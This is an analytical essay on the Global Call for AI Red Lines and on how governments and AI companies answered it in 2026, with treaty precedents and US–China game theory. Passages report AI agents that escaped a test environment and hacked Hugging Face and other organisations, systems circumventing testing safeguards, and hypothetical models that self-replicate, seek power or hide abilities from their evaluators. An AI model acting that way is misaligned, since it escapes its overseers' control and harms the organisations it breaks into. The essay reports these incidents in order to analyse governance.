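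But it might lack several governments that gave the earlier treaties weight. The Guardian listed Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Türkiye among the countries that preferred a non-binding agreement in November. The first four belong to both the mine and cluster munitions treaties. Without them, a new treaty would start with fewer of the countries that make advanced weapons.

The Guardian also reported that China and Iran expressed support or willingness for a new protocol. This is a reason to stay in the CCW, because China has accepted the CCW's protocols but has joined none of the three treaties that other states made without the major powers. China's willingness is hard to test, however, while Russia's objection makes a protocol impossible. Supporters of leaving can point to the CCW's record. Antena 3's *Roboții ucigași sunt deja aici*, a Romanian report also based on The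 Guardian, reports that the CCW has produced no new weapons law in 30 years and that states turned to other routes, as with cluster munitions. This overlooks the CCW's 2003 protocol, although that protocol deals mainly with clearing up unexploded munitions and bans no weapon.

### Landmines and cluster munitions

ICRC (2026) lists landmines and cluster munitions among the weapons that treaties have successfully banned or restricted. Armies publish little about their stocks, so most of the evidence on these treaties comes from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, the research arm of the campaigns against these weapons. Its researchers favour the bans but also record their failures.

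The clearest effect is on the members. The Mine Ban Treaty's members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines. By the end of 2023, members of the Convention on Cluster Munitions had destroyed all their declared stocks, about 1.5 million munitions containing some 179 million bomblets. Breaches of the mine ban have been rare, and no member of the cluster munitions treaty is known to have used those weapons since joining.

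Production also fell. More than 50 countries once made anti-personnel mines, and the Monitor now lists about a dozen as producers, some of which have not made any for years. About half of the thirty-odd countries that made cluster munitions have stopped. Some of the companies that stopped were in countries that never joined the treaties. ST Engineering of Singapore announced in 2015 that it no longer made either weapon. A year later Textron, the last American manufacturer of cluster munitions, said it would end production, citing falling orders and the difficulty of getting foreign sales approved in the political climate. Norway's government pension fund and other investors had excluded both companies.

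State exports of anti-personnel mines almost ended, but only partly because of the treaty. The United States stopped exporting them in 1992, and several other countries followed before the treaty was concluded in 1997. The campaign that led to the treaty probably influenced these early decisions more than the treaty's terms did. The treaty then helped keep the trade from resuming for a long time, since most potential customers had promised not to buy.

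The treaties have had less effect on the armies of non-member states at war. India and Pakistan laid large minefields along their border in 2001 and 2002, Myanmar's army has used mines for decades, and Russia has used them extensively in Ukraine. Both Russia and Ukraine have used cluster munitions since 2022. The United States also relaxed its restraint on transfers. It began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023 and agreed in November 2024 to supply anti-personnel mines, although Ukraine belonged to the treaty that bans them.

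Recorded casualties from mines and other leftover explosives fell from about 25 a day in 1999 to about nine a day in 2013, then rose to about 17 a day in 2024. Clearance contributed to the fall, while wars in Syria, Myanmar and Ukraine and homemade mines laid by armed groups caused the rise. The figures show that a treaty without the major powers can reduce harm in peacetime and within member countries, but they give less reason to expect restraint from a non-member fighting for territory.

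### The withdrawals of 2025 and 2026

Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland, which all border Russia, gave notice in the summer of 2025 that they were leaving the Mine Ban Treaty. Withdrawal takes effect six months after notice, so the three Baltic states were out by the end of December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. Lithuania had already left the cluster munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so.

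The Polish and Baltic defence ministers explained their decision in a joint statement in March 2025, saying that the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown considerably since their countries joined and that their forces needed the freedom to choose any weapon that might help defend NATO's eastern flank. Finland's government argued that the army needed more varied ways to prepare for a changed security environment. None of the five countries was under attack, but mines can slow an invader until allied troops arrive, and Russia, which never joined the treaty, is free to use them.

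Ukraine could not leave the Mine Ban Treaty because members cannot withdraw while they are fighting a war. In July 2025, it instead told the other members that it was suspending the treaty's operation. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and several members disputed Ukraine's right to do this.

More than 160 states remain in the treaty, including Norway, which also borders Russia but decided to stay. All five countries that left remain parties to the CCW's 1996 protocol on mines, so they still have to make their mines detectable and record where they lay them. That protocol, which disappointed campaigners as too weak in 1996, is now the main limit specifically on these armies' use of mines.

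The withdrawals suggest that many governments gave up landmines partly because they did not expect to need them. A treaty on autonomous weapons would be harder to sustain, because armies already regard drones as essential. A government near Russia is unlikely to accept limits that would leave its drones useless when the enemy jams their radio links. A treaty that bans a narrow class of weapons and regulates the rest would be easier for such governments to keep than a complete ban. Drafters can also require a longer notice period for withdrawal, though this might discourage the same governments from joining.

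### The nuclear ban treaty

The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons has more than 70 members and took effect in January 2021. None of the nine nuclear-armed states has joined, and all nine are modernising their arsenals. No NATO country has joined either, nor has Japan, which relies on American nuclear protection. The treaty's members had no nuclear weapons when they joined, and most had already renounced them under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, so they had little to give up.

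Supporters of the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons hope that it will make nuclear weapons less respectable over time, and there are small signs of this. In 2018 ABP, the large Dutch pension fund for public employees, decided to sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons, although the Netherlands had cast the only vote against the treaty. In October 2020, as the treaty approached the 50 ratifications it needed to enter into force, the United States wrote to governments that had ratified it and urged them to withdraw. Washington evidently thought the treaty could do some harm to American policy, though no nuclear-armed state has changed its arsenal because of it.

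The landmine treaty attracted countries that made, exported and stockpiled mines, including Italy, once one of the largest exporters. Its members therefore changed their own conduct at once, whatever the absent powers did, while the nuclear treaty depends almost entirely on influencing countries outside it. The organisers of the Global Call for AI Red Lines cite both treaties as precedents, but the two offer very different reasons to hope that an agreement without the major powers would work.

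### A coalition that buys AI but builds little of it

On this test, a red-lines treaty among willing states looks more like the nuclear ban. American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI systems. According to dpa-AFX, Guterres told a UN summit on AI safety in Barbados in November 2026 that the capacity to weaponise AI was concentrated in two countries and a limited number of companies. A ban agreed by governments in Canada, Europe, Latin America and Africa would directly bind a few developers, such as Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada, whose models are less capable than the leading ones.

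But a company that sells AI needs customers in many countries, whereas a nuclear power can keep its missiles without the consent of countries such as Austria. Even without a treaty or a new law, governments can refuse to buy from a developer that crosses a red line, though this affects only public contracts. They can also ask for early access to models so that their own experts can test them, as Britain's AI Security Institute does under voluntary agreements with developers. A coalition could make this access a condition of sale and publish the test results, which would also inform governments outside it.

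The ozone negotiations are a better precedent than any weapons treaty for an agreement that starts without some major powers. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 required its members to stop importing CFCs from countries outside it, and later restricted products that contained them. A country that refused the limits lost its export market among members. In 1990 the members added a fund to help developing countries pay for alternatives, and China and India, which had held back, joined over the next two years. The members used both a penalty and a payment, so it is hard to say how much the import ban achieved alone. They also accounted for most of the world's CFC consumption from the start, because the protocol could not take effect until countries representing two-thirds of that consumption had ratified it.

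### Macron's condition for market access

French President Emmanuel Macron has proposed something similar for AI. In a video message to the Barbados summit, he argued that access to markets should depend on agreeing to the principles of the Paris Call for AI safety, a non-binding declaration he had launched two weeks earlier with governments and AI companies. A developer that refused could not sell its systems in countries that adopted the condition.

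Making a company's right to sell depend on keeping a voluntary promise would attach a legal consequence to breaking it. At present a company that signs the Paris Call and then ignores it risks only criticism. Under such a condition, a regulator could investigate the company and order it to stop. The condition could also reduce the disadvantage of signing, since a competitor that refused would lose customers.

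However, the proposal is only as demanding as the principles behind it. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the Paris Call at once, and that the French safety group CeSIA, which helps run the Global Call, complained that the Paris Call is too weak. A condition that the leading companies have already met would exclude only those that refuse to sign. To work as a red line, the condition would have to require proof that a system stays within stated limits, and even the Global Call's supporters doubt that developers can yet provide it.

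Macron also cannot impose the condition by himself, because the European Union sets the rules for its single market. *ماكرون يدفع نحو تشديد الرقابة على الذكاء الاصطناعي*, a German news agency report in the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, noted that no official EU representative was on the list of participants in the online talks that produced the Paris Call. But the EU already has much of the necessary law. Since August 2025, its AI Act has required providers of the most capable models, wherever they are based, to assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine them and, as a last resort, restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the market. The EU could therefore add specific red lines to rules that companies already have to follow. Other countries could then copy them, spreading the same condition without a treaty.

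The size of the participating markets matters a great deal. A developer would think hard before leaving the EU, with its 450 million people, but could leave a small country with little loss. At the Barbados summit, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said that AI needed to spread faster, especially in the global South. Microsoft has an obvious interest in that, but many governments in poorer countries also want more access to AI and would be reluctant to threaten to refuse it. Developers can also put pressure on governments by withholding their products. Meta withheld some of its models from Europe in 2024 because of regulatory uncertainty, which left European businesses and users without them.

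The US government could also retaliate. In August 2025 President Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he thought discriminated against American technology companies, and similar threats helped to postpone the shipping emissions plan that October. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the Paris Call talks, so Washington is willing to discuss the subject, but joining talks is much easier for it than accepting a rule that could shut American products out of Europe.

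### Would development move to where no rule applies?

Opponents of a partial treaty argue that it would push AI development towards countries outside it. Companies might move their research, or careful developers might lose business to careless ones, leaving the world with more dangerous systems and fewer people able to restrain them. The red-lines organisers make much the same argument against relying on national rules, and if it is true of one country's law, it also partly applies to an agreement among fifty countries.

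Most of this development is already in the United States and China, outside any such treaty, so a coalition that barred dangerous products from its own markets could hardly drive OpenAI out of California. It might discourage companies from building new laboratories or data centres in member countries, which would be a real loss to those countries but add little to the global danger. A rule that applies where a product is sold also gives a developer no reason to move, since a company in Nevada and one in Paris would need the same approval to sell in Madrid.

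The objection is stronger against a rule on how companies train or develop models, because that rule would apply where the developer works. It is also stronger if a coalition's ban leads its member governments to stop safety research on dangerous capabilities. Drafters could avoid the second problem by exempting such research, as the December 2025 rolling text did for training and countermeasures.

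Conditions on sale leave two large gaps. Anyone can download an openly published model, so a government would have to act against the businesses and websites that offer it, and determined users would still get it. A company or a state can also use a system internally without selling it, for example to build the next model or for military purposes, so customs officers and market regulators would never check it. A ban on AI impersonating people would be easy to enforce through the market, but a ban on uncontrolled self-improvement would need the cooperation of the governments where the laboratories are.

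## What the AI red-lines campaign sought in 2026 and what governments did

The organisers of the Global Call hoped to win that cooperation during 2026 in four steps: initial red lines at the New Delhi summit in February, a brief from the UN's scientific panel, an outcome document from the Global Dialogue in Geneva in July, and by December a General Assembly resolution or a ministerial statement on treaty talks. They wanted to build on promises governments and companies had made in Seoul in 2024, so the plan depended partly on how well those promises had been kept.

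### The Seoul promises

At the Seoul AI summit in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories included OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai. Each company promised to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model or system would be intolerable unless adequately reduced, and to publish a framework containing them before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below the thresholds. These thresholds resemble red lines, but each company set its own.

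At the Seoul summit, ministers promised shared thresholds and were to have proposals ready for discussion before the Paris summit. China took part in Seoul but did not sign the ministers' statement. In Paris, governments issued a declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI that contained no thresholds, and the United States and Britain refused to sign it. The governments' part of the Seoul promise lapsed without an announcement.

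The companies did better. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, counted 12 of the 20 companies that had signed as having published frameworks in 2025. Some were late. Elon Musk's company xAI published a draft in time for Paris, but took about six months to publish the revised version it had promised within three.

A company that stops development risks losing ground to rivals that continue, and the companies soon wrote that worry into their frameworks. The organisers of the Global Call quote a passage in which OpenAI promises to "halt further development" of models above a critical level of cyber-offence until it has specified adequate safeguards. But when OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic had made the firmest pledge, to pause development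 if its safeguards fell behind its models. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new policy took effect on 24 February, days after the Delhi summit.

In July 2026, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* still cited both companies' frameworks as proof that red lines "have already started being operationalized". The loosened clauses weaken that proof, but they also support the campaign's main argument. If a company will stop only if its rivals stop, governments could solve the problem by binding all of them at once. But a company may also be using competition as an excuse, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether it is.

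According to the organisers, Anthropic refused in early 2026 to remove two other limits, on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, from a $200 million contract with the US Department of War. More than a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their own companies to keep the same limits. Here a company was defending prohibitions against a government, the reverse of what the campaign had planned for.

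A 2025 California law made part of the Seoul promise compulsory by requiring the largest developers to publish their safety frameworks and follow them. The law's author, state senator Scott Wiener, signed the Global Call. Each company still chooses its own thresholds and can change them as long as it publishes the change and gives a reason.

### The campaign's calendar

Governments endorsed no red line in New Delhi. The organisers had suggested that governments turn the companies' Seoul pledges into shared risk thresholds, which countries could then write into national regulation and public procurement. The declaration that the United States and China both signed called for secure and trustworthy AI only in general terms, and India had built the summit around AI's economic and social impact. The organisers held their own meeting during the summit, but the declaration included nothing from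 it.

The scientific panel was a more promising target, because its members do not need a government's consent to describe a risk. The General Assembly created it in August 2025 as an independent body of 40 experts. The organisers wanted a brief setting out the scientific consensus on "technically clear and verifiable red lines". The panel had published at least two briefs by late November. Guterres welcomed the earlier one in September and invited experts from AI companies and safety institutes to contribute to the panel's work. The report by El Balad, an Egyptian news site, mentioned no list of red lines. In the later brief, according to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, the panel stressed the need to test models in local languages. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said that models perform worse, and may be less safe, in many African languages and Caribbean creoles. This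 is a real safety problem, but identifying it does not establish which conduct governments should prohibit.

The Global Dialogue met in Geneva in July. Guterres later said that 111 of the participating countries had never taken part in an international discussion of AI. No outcome document defining red lines is known, and the rules of the Dialogue made one unlikely. Under the General Assembly resolution that created it, the co-chairs summarise what speakers have said, and governments try to agree on "common understandings" only around the next Dialogue, in 2027, a year after the campaign's organisers wanted a negotiated result.

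The same resolution confines the panel and the Dialogue to non-military matters. Two of the organisers' examples, the bans on giving AI authority over nuclear launches and on weapons that kill without human control, therefore fell outside the remit of both bodies. The CCW could consider the weapons but not other uses of AI, and the REAIM summits on military AI produced only voluntary texts. A campaign for one agreement on several red lines would have had to work in at least two sets of forums with different rules.

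As of early December, there is no known General Assembly resolution welcoming red lines or ministerial statement launching treaty talks. A draft resolution submitted before the end of the year would technically satisfy the plan, but sponsors would have little to put in it. The resolution was meant to welcome red lines defined in the earlier steps, and nobody had defined them.

The organisers' account of their progress, written before the July Dialogue, mainly describes their activities. In six months they held six workshops in five countries and were in contact with diplomats from more than twenty. Participants included officials from the EU, Britain, Brazil, India, Singapore, Japan, Canada and Denmark. The organisers report that the same six areas "surfaced independently" at every workshop: help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, offensive cyber capabilities, autonomous weapons,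 mass manipulation and the safety of children.

The six areas were not identified entirely independently, because the campaign that convened the workshops had already published examples in all of them. The omission of mass surveillance is more informative. It appears among the organisers' examples, and all 193 members of UNESCO adopted a recommendation against using AI for it in 2021. Governments that can easily condemn surveillance in a non-binding text may be less willing to discuss a ban with verification.

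The organisers also list the Chinese premier Li Qiang, the American vice-president JD Vance and Pope Francis among political leaders who have supported binding international guardrails. Francis died in April 2025, five months before the campaign began, and Vance belongs to an administration that rejects global governance of AI. A more useful sign of progress is a March 2026 report in which the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the body that enforces the chemical weapons ban, began to list ways people could misuse AI to make such weapons.

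As of early December, the organisers are not known to have commented on the approaching deadline, although CeSIA criticised the Paris Call in November.

### A call from twenty countries

Between late September and late November, governments and companies took several initiatives on the most capable AI systems, though these were not part of the campaign's plan. The table lists them by date.

| Initiative | Who took part | Who is missing | Nearest thing to a prohibition |
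|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish–Norwegian call, 21 September | 20 countries and the European Commission, later 32 countries and the Commission | The United States and China | AI "must remain under human direction, oversight and control" |
| US–China dialogue, announced 25 September | The two governments | Every other government | None announced |
| White House accord, 29 September | President Trump and six American companies | All other governments, Chinese developers, Microsoft and Amazon | Companies are to ensure that their models do not hack |
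| Paris Call, 9 November | 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, by Macron's count | China | Developers are to have ways of interrupting their models |
| Bridgetown appeal, 23 November | The UN and Barbados, as hosts | Any formal list of supporters | None for AI in general |

Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched their appeal during the General Assembly's high-level week. The President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026) lists 22 signatories. Finland's president and prime minister both signed, so the signatories represent 20 countries and the Commission, though some press reports counted 21 or 22 countries. The countries represented include Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates. Britain and France did not sign at first (Hindustan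 Times, *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models*, 2026), and neither did Italy or Poland.

The leaders asked companies to adopt transparent safety protocols, including "mandatory pre-deployment testing", and to give independent evaluators enough access to assess risks. The word "mandatory" is odd in a request to companies, because only governments can require testing of every company. The leaders asked governments only to coordinate standards, share reports of serious incidents and spread testing expertise to all regions.

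They also asked UN members to "explore" creating an institution that could set standards, enable verification and convene states "when capability thresholds are crossed". This part of their proposal is the closest to the Global Call, which also proposes thresholds and verification. But the companies in Seoul had accepted that crossing a threshold without adequate safeguards would be intolerable, while the Finnish–Norwegian version provides only for a meeting when one is crossed. The leaders also set no threshold, so the institution would first have to decide when to convene states.

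The vagueness was partly deliberate. According to InfoCom's *22 χώρες ζητούν διεθνή εποπτεία της AI υπό ανθρώπινο έλεγχο* (2026), which draws on a Politico interview, Stubb hoped to bring in the United States and China later. He personally preferred a new UN body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, but left the form open because some governments had reservations about the UN. The organisers also chose not to ask for a pause or slowdown. Støre wanted the G7 and the coming British presidency of the G20 to take up the subject.

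The approach has brought in more countries. HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* quotes the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, as saying that 32 states and the Commission had signed by November. Gill chaired the GGE when it drafted the first principles on autonomous weapons, so he has experience with broad texts that fall far short of a treaty. Neither the United States nor China is known to have joined.

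### Washington, with Beijing and alone

The American government preferred to deal with China directly and with its own companies informally. The Straits Times' *Singapore joins EU and other nations in call for control* reported that senior officials of the two countries met on 20 September, four days before Trump and Xi were due to meet, and pledged further talks on AI safety. Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026) reported that the summit produced a channel for communicating about AI incidents and a regular dialogue, whose next exchange was due by November. No published outcome of that exchange is known as of early December.

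A channel of this kind can stop one government from mistaking an accident for an attack, but it doesn't limit what either government builds. The two governments' only public AI red line, human control over the use of nuclear weapons, dates from November 2024, under President Biden and ten months before the Global Call. It has no verification, and neither government had to give anything up, since neither was proposing to let a machine make the decision.

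On 29 September, Trump signed what the White House calls an accord on "Super Intelligence", its preferred name for AI, with the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta and xAI, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* quotes much of the text. Each company agrees to monitor its models' capabilities and alignment, meaning whether they behave as intended, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls, and an independent committee of the board receives the reports.

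The companies also promised to "ensure that their models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This is the closest any of the year's texts came to describing forbidden conduct. But the companies made it a goal of their internal controls and set no consequence if a model fails to meet it. The promise also covers only "unintended" hacking, so a company could still have its model hack on purpose, for instance to test a client's defences.

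The accord is voluntary. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as an agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The companies acknowledged that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. Trump has ruled out federal regulation of AI, according to El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?*, and the task force he set up on 4 October has no stated role in enforcing the accord. However, one member, Andrew Ferguson, chairs the Federal Trade Commission, which can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that advertised its compliance but ignored the accord might therefore face some legal risk.

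Unlike the diplomatic texts, the accord now has deadlines. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), citing a White House statement, reports that the companies agreed at a meeting on 3 December that by 31 December 2026 they would form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting the controls in place. They also committed to minimum internal standards by 31 January 2027 and "will aim" to have a board committee review compliance by then.

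The first of these dates, 31 December, is also the Global Call's deadline. By then the campaign will probably not have secured an international agreement, but six companies should have named an auditor, which anyone can check. The dates are easy to meet because the companies control every step. They choose and pay the auditor, and they write the standards it will judge them by. An auditor who finds serious faults can report them to the board, but the published wording does not oblige a company to stop training or withdraw a model.

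### Paris and Bridgetown

Macron's meeting on 9 November brought governments and companies together in one text. According to ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026), which relies on the French presidency's statement, about fifty people took part, some online. They included the leaders of Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone, and executives from seven companies. The meeting continued talks that political and company leaders began at the G7 summit in Évian in June. The published list of participants includes the US Treasury secretary but nobody from China.

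The Paris Call contains more detailed promises than the Finnish–Norwegian one. Governments, developers and researchers promised to build a common framework for evaluating advanced models, using the existing international network of AI safety institutes. The evaluations would focus on cyberattacks, on nuclear, radiological, biological and chemical risks, and on loss of control, and non-sensitive results would go into a public repository. Governments planned confidential channels for whistleblowers and promised to clarify who is liable for large-scale harm. Developers agreed to disclose the known risks of their systems, let qualified outsiders examine the systems, and set up mechanisms to interrupt them.

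The last promise resembles one of the Global Call's examples, a ban on developing systems that nobody can shut down immediately after losing control of them. A developer that signed the Paris Call must have an interruption mechanism, and the red line would also bar it from building a system that could defeat one. The French presidency's statement included no timetable or sanctions, as Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026) noted. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, added that states could monitor models in different ways.

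Two weeks later, Guterres and Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. The hosts planned no negotiated outcome and kept military uses off the agenda. In his address, Guterres urged states "to develop within the next year" a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent and credible oversight, according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. At the close, on the same day, he asked them to "begin discussions" on one, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. The request on autonomous weapons had also changed from concluding a treaty to beginning negotiations, but over three years.

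The framework would not be a treaty either. Gill said beforehand that it was meant to give countries a structure for building their own safety systems. Noroeste's *Guterres advierte que la IA traerá un cambio histórico de poder* lists its elements as shared safety measures, common approaches to testing, standards, basic transparency, independent evaluation of advanced models, and help for countries that need it. None of these is a prohibition. Guterres did repeat his demand for a ban on autonomous weapons, although the summit was not dealing with them.

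Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* called the result a political appeal and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. The appeal also proposed a fund of about $3 billion to help countries test and use AI, but named no donors. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether his deadline still matters. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that he will recommend the subject to his successor.

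Mottley was more specific than the text her summit produced. She said that a laboratory should pay if one of its AI agents hacked a bank in Barbados, and that her government should buy models only on the condition that it could cut them off. Barbados could put this condition in its contracts without waiting for the UN, although a supplier might refuse to sell to so small a customer.

### The campaign or the incidents?

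The timing suggests that the year's AI incidents moved governments much more than the campaign did. The campaign was five months old when the Delhi summit produced its general declaration, and ten months old at the Geneva Dialogue. In July OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a widely used library of AI models. Anthropic and Meta then reported that their own models had hacked other organisations during tests. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, warned publicly that AI could kill the human race by the end of the decade, and a few days later Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk called for slower development. The Finnish–Norwegian call followed on 21 September.

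The signatories gave these events as their reasons. Their text refers to AI systems "circumventing testing safeguards, exploiting vulnerabilities and gaining unauthorized access to real-world systems", and to warnings from scientists and executives. It mentions neither red lines nor the Global Call. cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* also gave reports of the newest systems' capabilities as the trigger.

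The incidents also help explain the content of the autumn's texts. Testing had failed in public, so governments asked for better tests, outside evaluators and prompt reports of accidents. The companies promised that their models would not hack. The campaign's workshops had ranked mass manipulation and child safety beside cyberattacks, but no comparable scandal had involved either, and the published accounts of these texts do not mention them.

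The July attack may not have crossed any of the campaign's own lines. The organisers' example of a red line for cyber risks would prohibit the "uncontrolled release" of agents able to disrupt critical infrastructure. OpenAI had not released the agents, and they attacked a library of AI models rather than something like a power grid. The example on shutting systems down would apply only if OpenAI had been unable to stop the agents. A government that wanted to turn public alarm into a prohibition would have needed wording that covered the attack, and the campaign had left the wording to later talks between scientists and diplomats.

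The campaign probably had some influence that is harder to trace. Of the seven countries whose officials the organisers name as workshop participants, Canada, Denmark and Singapore signed the Finnish–Norwegian call on the first day, as did the European Commission. Britain, Brazil, India and Japan did not. Three in seven is well above the rate among all countries, but countries that send officials to a workshop on AI risk are already interested in the subject. Yoshua Bengio, one of the Global Call's best-known signatories, took part in the Paris meeting, though he would have been an obvious person to invite even without the campaign.

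Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about AI at the General Assembly in 2026, up from three in 2017. The increase shows how much attention the subject now gets, but it doesn't measure the effect of the campaign, which launched only in 2025. Between 2017 and 2026, AI also changed from a specialist topic into a product that hundreds of millions of people use. A count for 2025 would be a more useful comparison.

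Some critics think governments were wrong to respond to the incidents with international initiatives. Matthias Spielkamp, director of the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, welcomed the concern behind the Finnish–Norwegian call but told reporters that a global agreement would take years while companies carried on as before. In his view, the main problem is that politicians have lost control of the companies, and the technology is secondary. He argued that the EU and the US government could already enforce European AI law and existing laws against hacking. The threat of prison for executives or fines in the billions, he said, would soon end the irresponsible conduct.

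His objection applies more strongly to the Global Call, which asks for a more ambitious agreement. But hacking laws generally punish people who meant to break in, and nobody is known to have ordered the agents to do so in July. Prosecutors would need to show that a person was at least reckless, and in many countries the hacking offence requires more than that. Fines under the EU's AI Act do not depend on intent, but they apply only to companies that supply the European market. Civil liability might cover more of these cases, including Mottley's hypothetical bank. It is one of the points that the governments behind the Paris Call committed to clarifying, but they did not say when.

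## Intermediate outcomes a red-lines campaign could aim for

The autumn's texts contained no binding prohibition, so the organisers of the Global Call will have to choose what to ask for next once their deadline passes on 31 December. They can draw on several published designs, but most describe a finished system and include little about the first step towards one.

### Designs already on paper

In March 2024 Chinese and Western researchers, among them Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao of Tsinghua University, met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five things that no AI system should be able to do: copy or improve itself without human approval and help, unduly increase its own power, substantially help anyone design weapons of mass destruction, carry out cyberattacks on its own that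 cause serious losses, or consistently mislead its designers or regulators about whether it might cross the other lines. The last item matters for testing the other four, because a system that can hide an ability can pass a test meant to detect it.

The scientists also outlined ways to enforce the red lines. Governments would register models and training runs above a certain size or capability. A country would keep its access to world markets only if an international audit found that its domestic rules met a common standard. This proposal came more than two years before a similar idea from Macron, and it put pressure on governments as well as companies. Developers would have to show that their systems stay within the lines. The scientists did not represent any government, but officials in Washington or Beijing would find it hard to dismiss the list as the other side's text.

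The organisers of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* want a treaty to harmonise the rules, national regulators to license advanced systems and punish violations, and a technical body to verify compliance, perhaps with help from the existing network of AI safety institutes. At the launch, some readers who shared the organisers' worries complained that they could not tell what the campaign wanted to forbid.

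Other designs are based on computing power. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) recommends a treaty that would put training runs above a set amount of computation under strict oversight. Auditors would examine the models, the developer's security and its management, and a network of AI safety institutes could halt development if the risks were unacceptable. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes further, proposing that a coalition led by the United States and China cap the scale of training and restrict dangerous research. Inspectors would check the cap by tracking AI chips, and people could still use today's applications.

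A cap also needs conditions for relaxing it, because governments will hesitate to accept a limit if they cannot tell when it will end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, points out that nobody has settled what those conditions should be, and reviews existing agreements for examples to follow.

Koh and Walton (2026), in *How International Lawyers Should Answer AI Leaders' Wakeup Call*, argue that the technology companies' own warnings demand urgent international legal work. Their argument supports starting soon but doesn't establish what governments could sign within a year or two. Six results seem possible in that time. Three are things governments could agree on (a prohibition, a threshold, a duty to report), and the other three are ways to commit them to further work.

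### A narrow prohibition between Washington and Beijing

The precedent is the meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, where Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Each government reported this in its own account of the meeting, and the two governments signed no joint document.

The promise covers less than the campaign implies. In Lima the presidents mentioned only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Global Call's example of a nuclear red line would also forbid handing "critical command-and-control decisions" to AI, and the organisers describe this as a principle the two countries have agreed to. An AI system could wrongly warn a president of incoming missiles without breaking the promise, as long as a person gave the order to fire back.

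Still, China had declined to endorse a broader version in the Seoul blueprint two months earlier, so the narrow wording and the choice of partner probably mattered. Congress wrote a similar policy into its annual defence act that December, which gives the promise some support in American law. Britain and France had made a comparable promise jointly with the United States in 2022. Russia is not known to have made one. If it did, all five nuclear powers recognised by the Non-Proliferation Treaty would have made such a promise.

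*Guardrails for the machine age*, a commentary in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard before the Trump–Xi summit in September, urged the two presidents to build on the nuclear consensus. It proposed strict containment of self-improving models, joint early warning of AI-driven cyber and biological threats, and outside audits before release. The summit produced a dialogue and a channel for incidents, but no prohibition.

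Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each country. Whether they are right depends on what a government thinks it would gain by racing alone. Suppose a government values the outcome at 4 if both countries hold back, 3 if only it races, 2 if both race, and 0 if only the other races. If the other country holds back with probability *p*, the expected value of restraint is 4*p* and that of racing is 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*), so restraint is better when *p* is above two-thirds. But if the government values racing alone at 5, because it expects a lead to bring lasting dominance, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Racing is then better whatever the other country does, so trust cannot make restraint the better choice in a single round.

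The same calculation explains why the Lima promise could do without inspectors. A country that keeps humans in charge of its missiles while its rival cheats loses little, so the value of holding back alone might be 1.5 instead of 0. Restraint is then the better choice once *p* passes one-third. But a government that limited the training of more capable models alone could fall badly behind. The two powers can therefore agree without inspectors to avoid acts that neither much wants to commit, while a ban on something useful needs verification to raise *p*.

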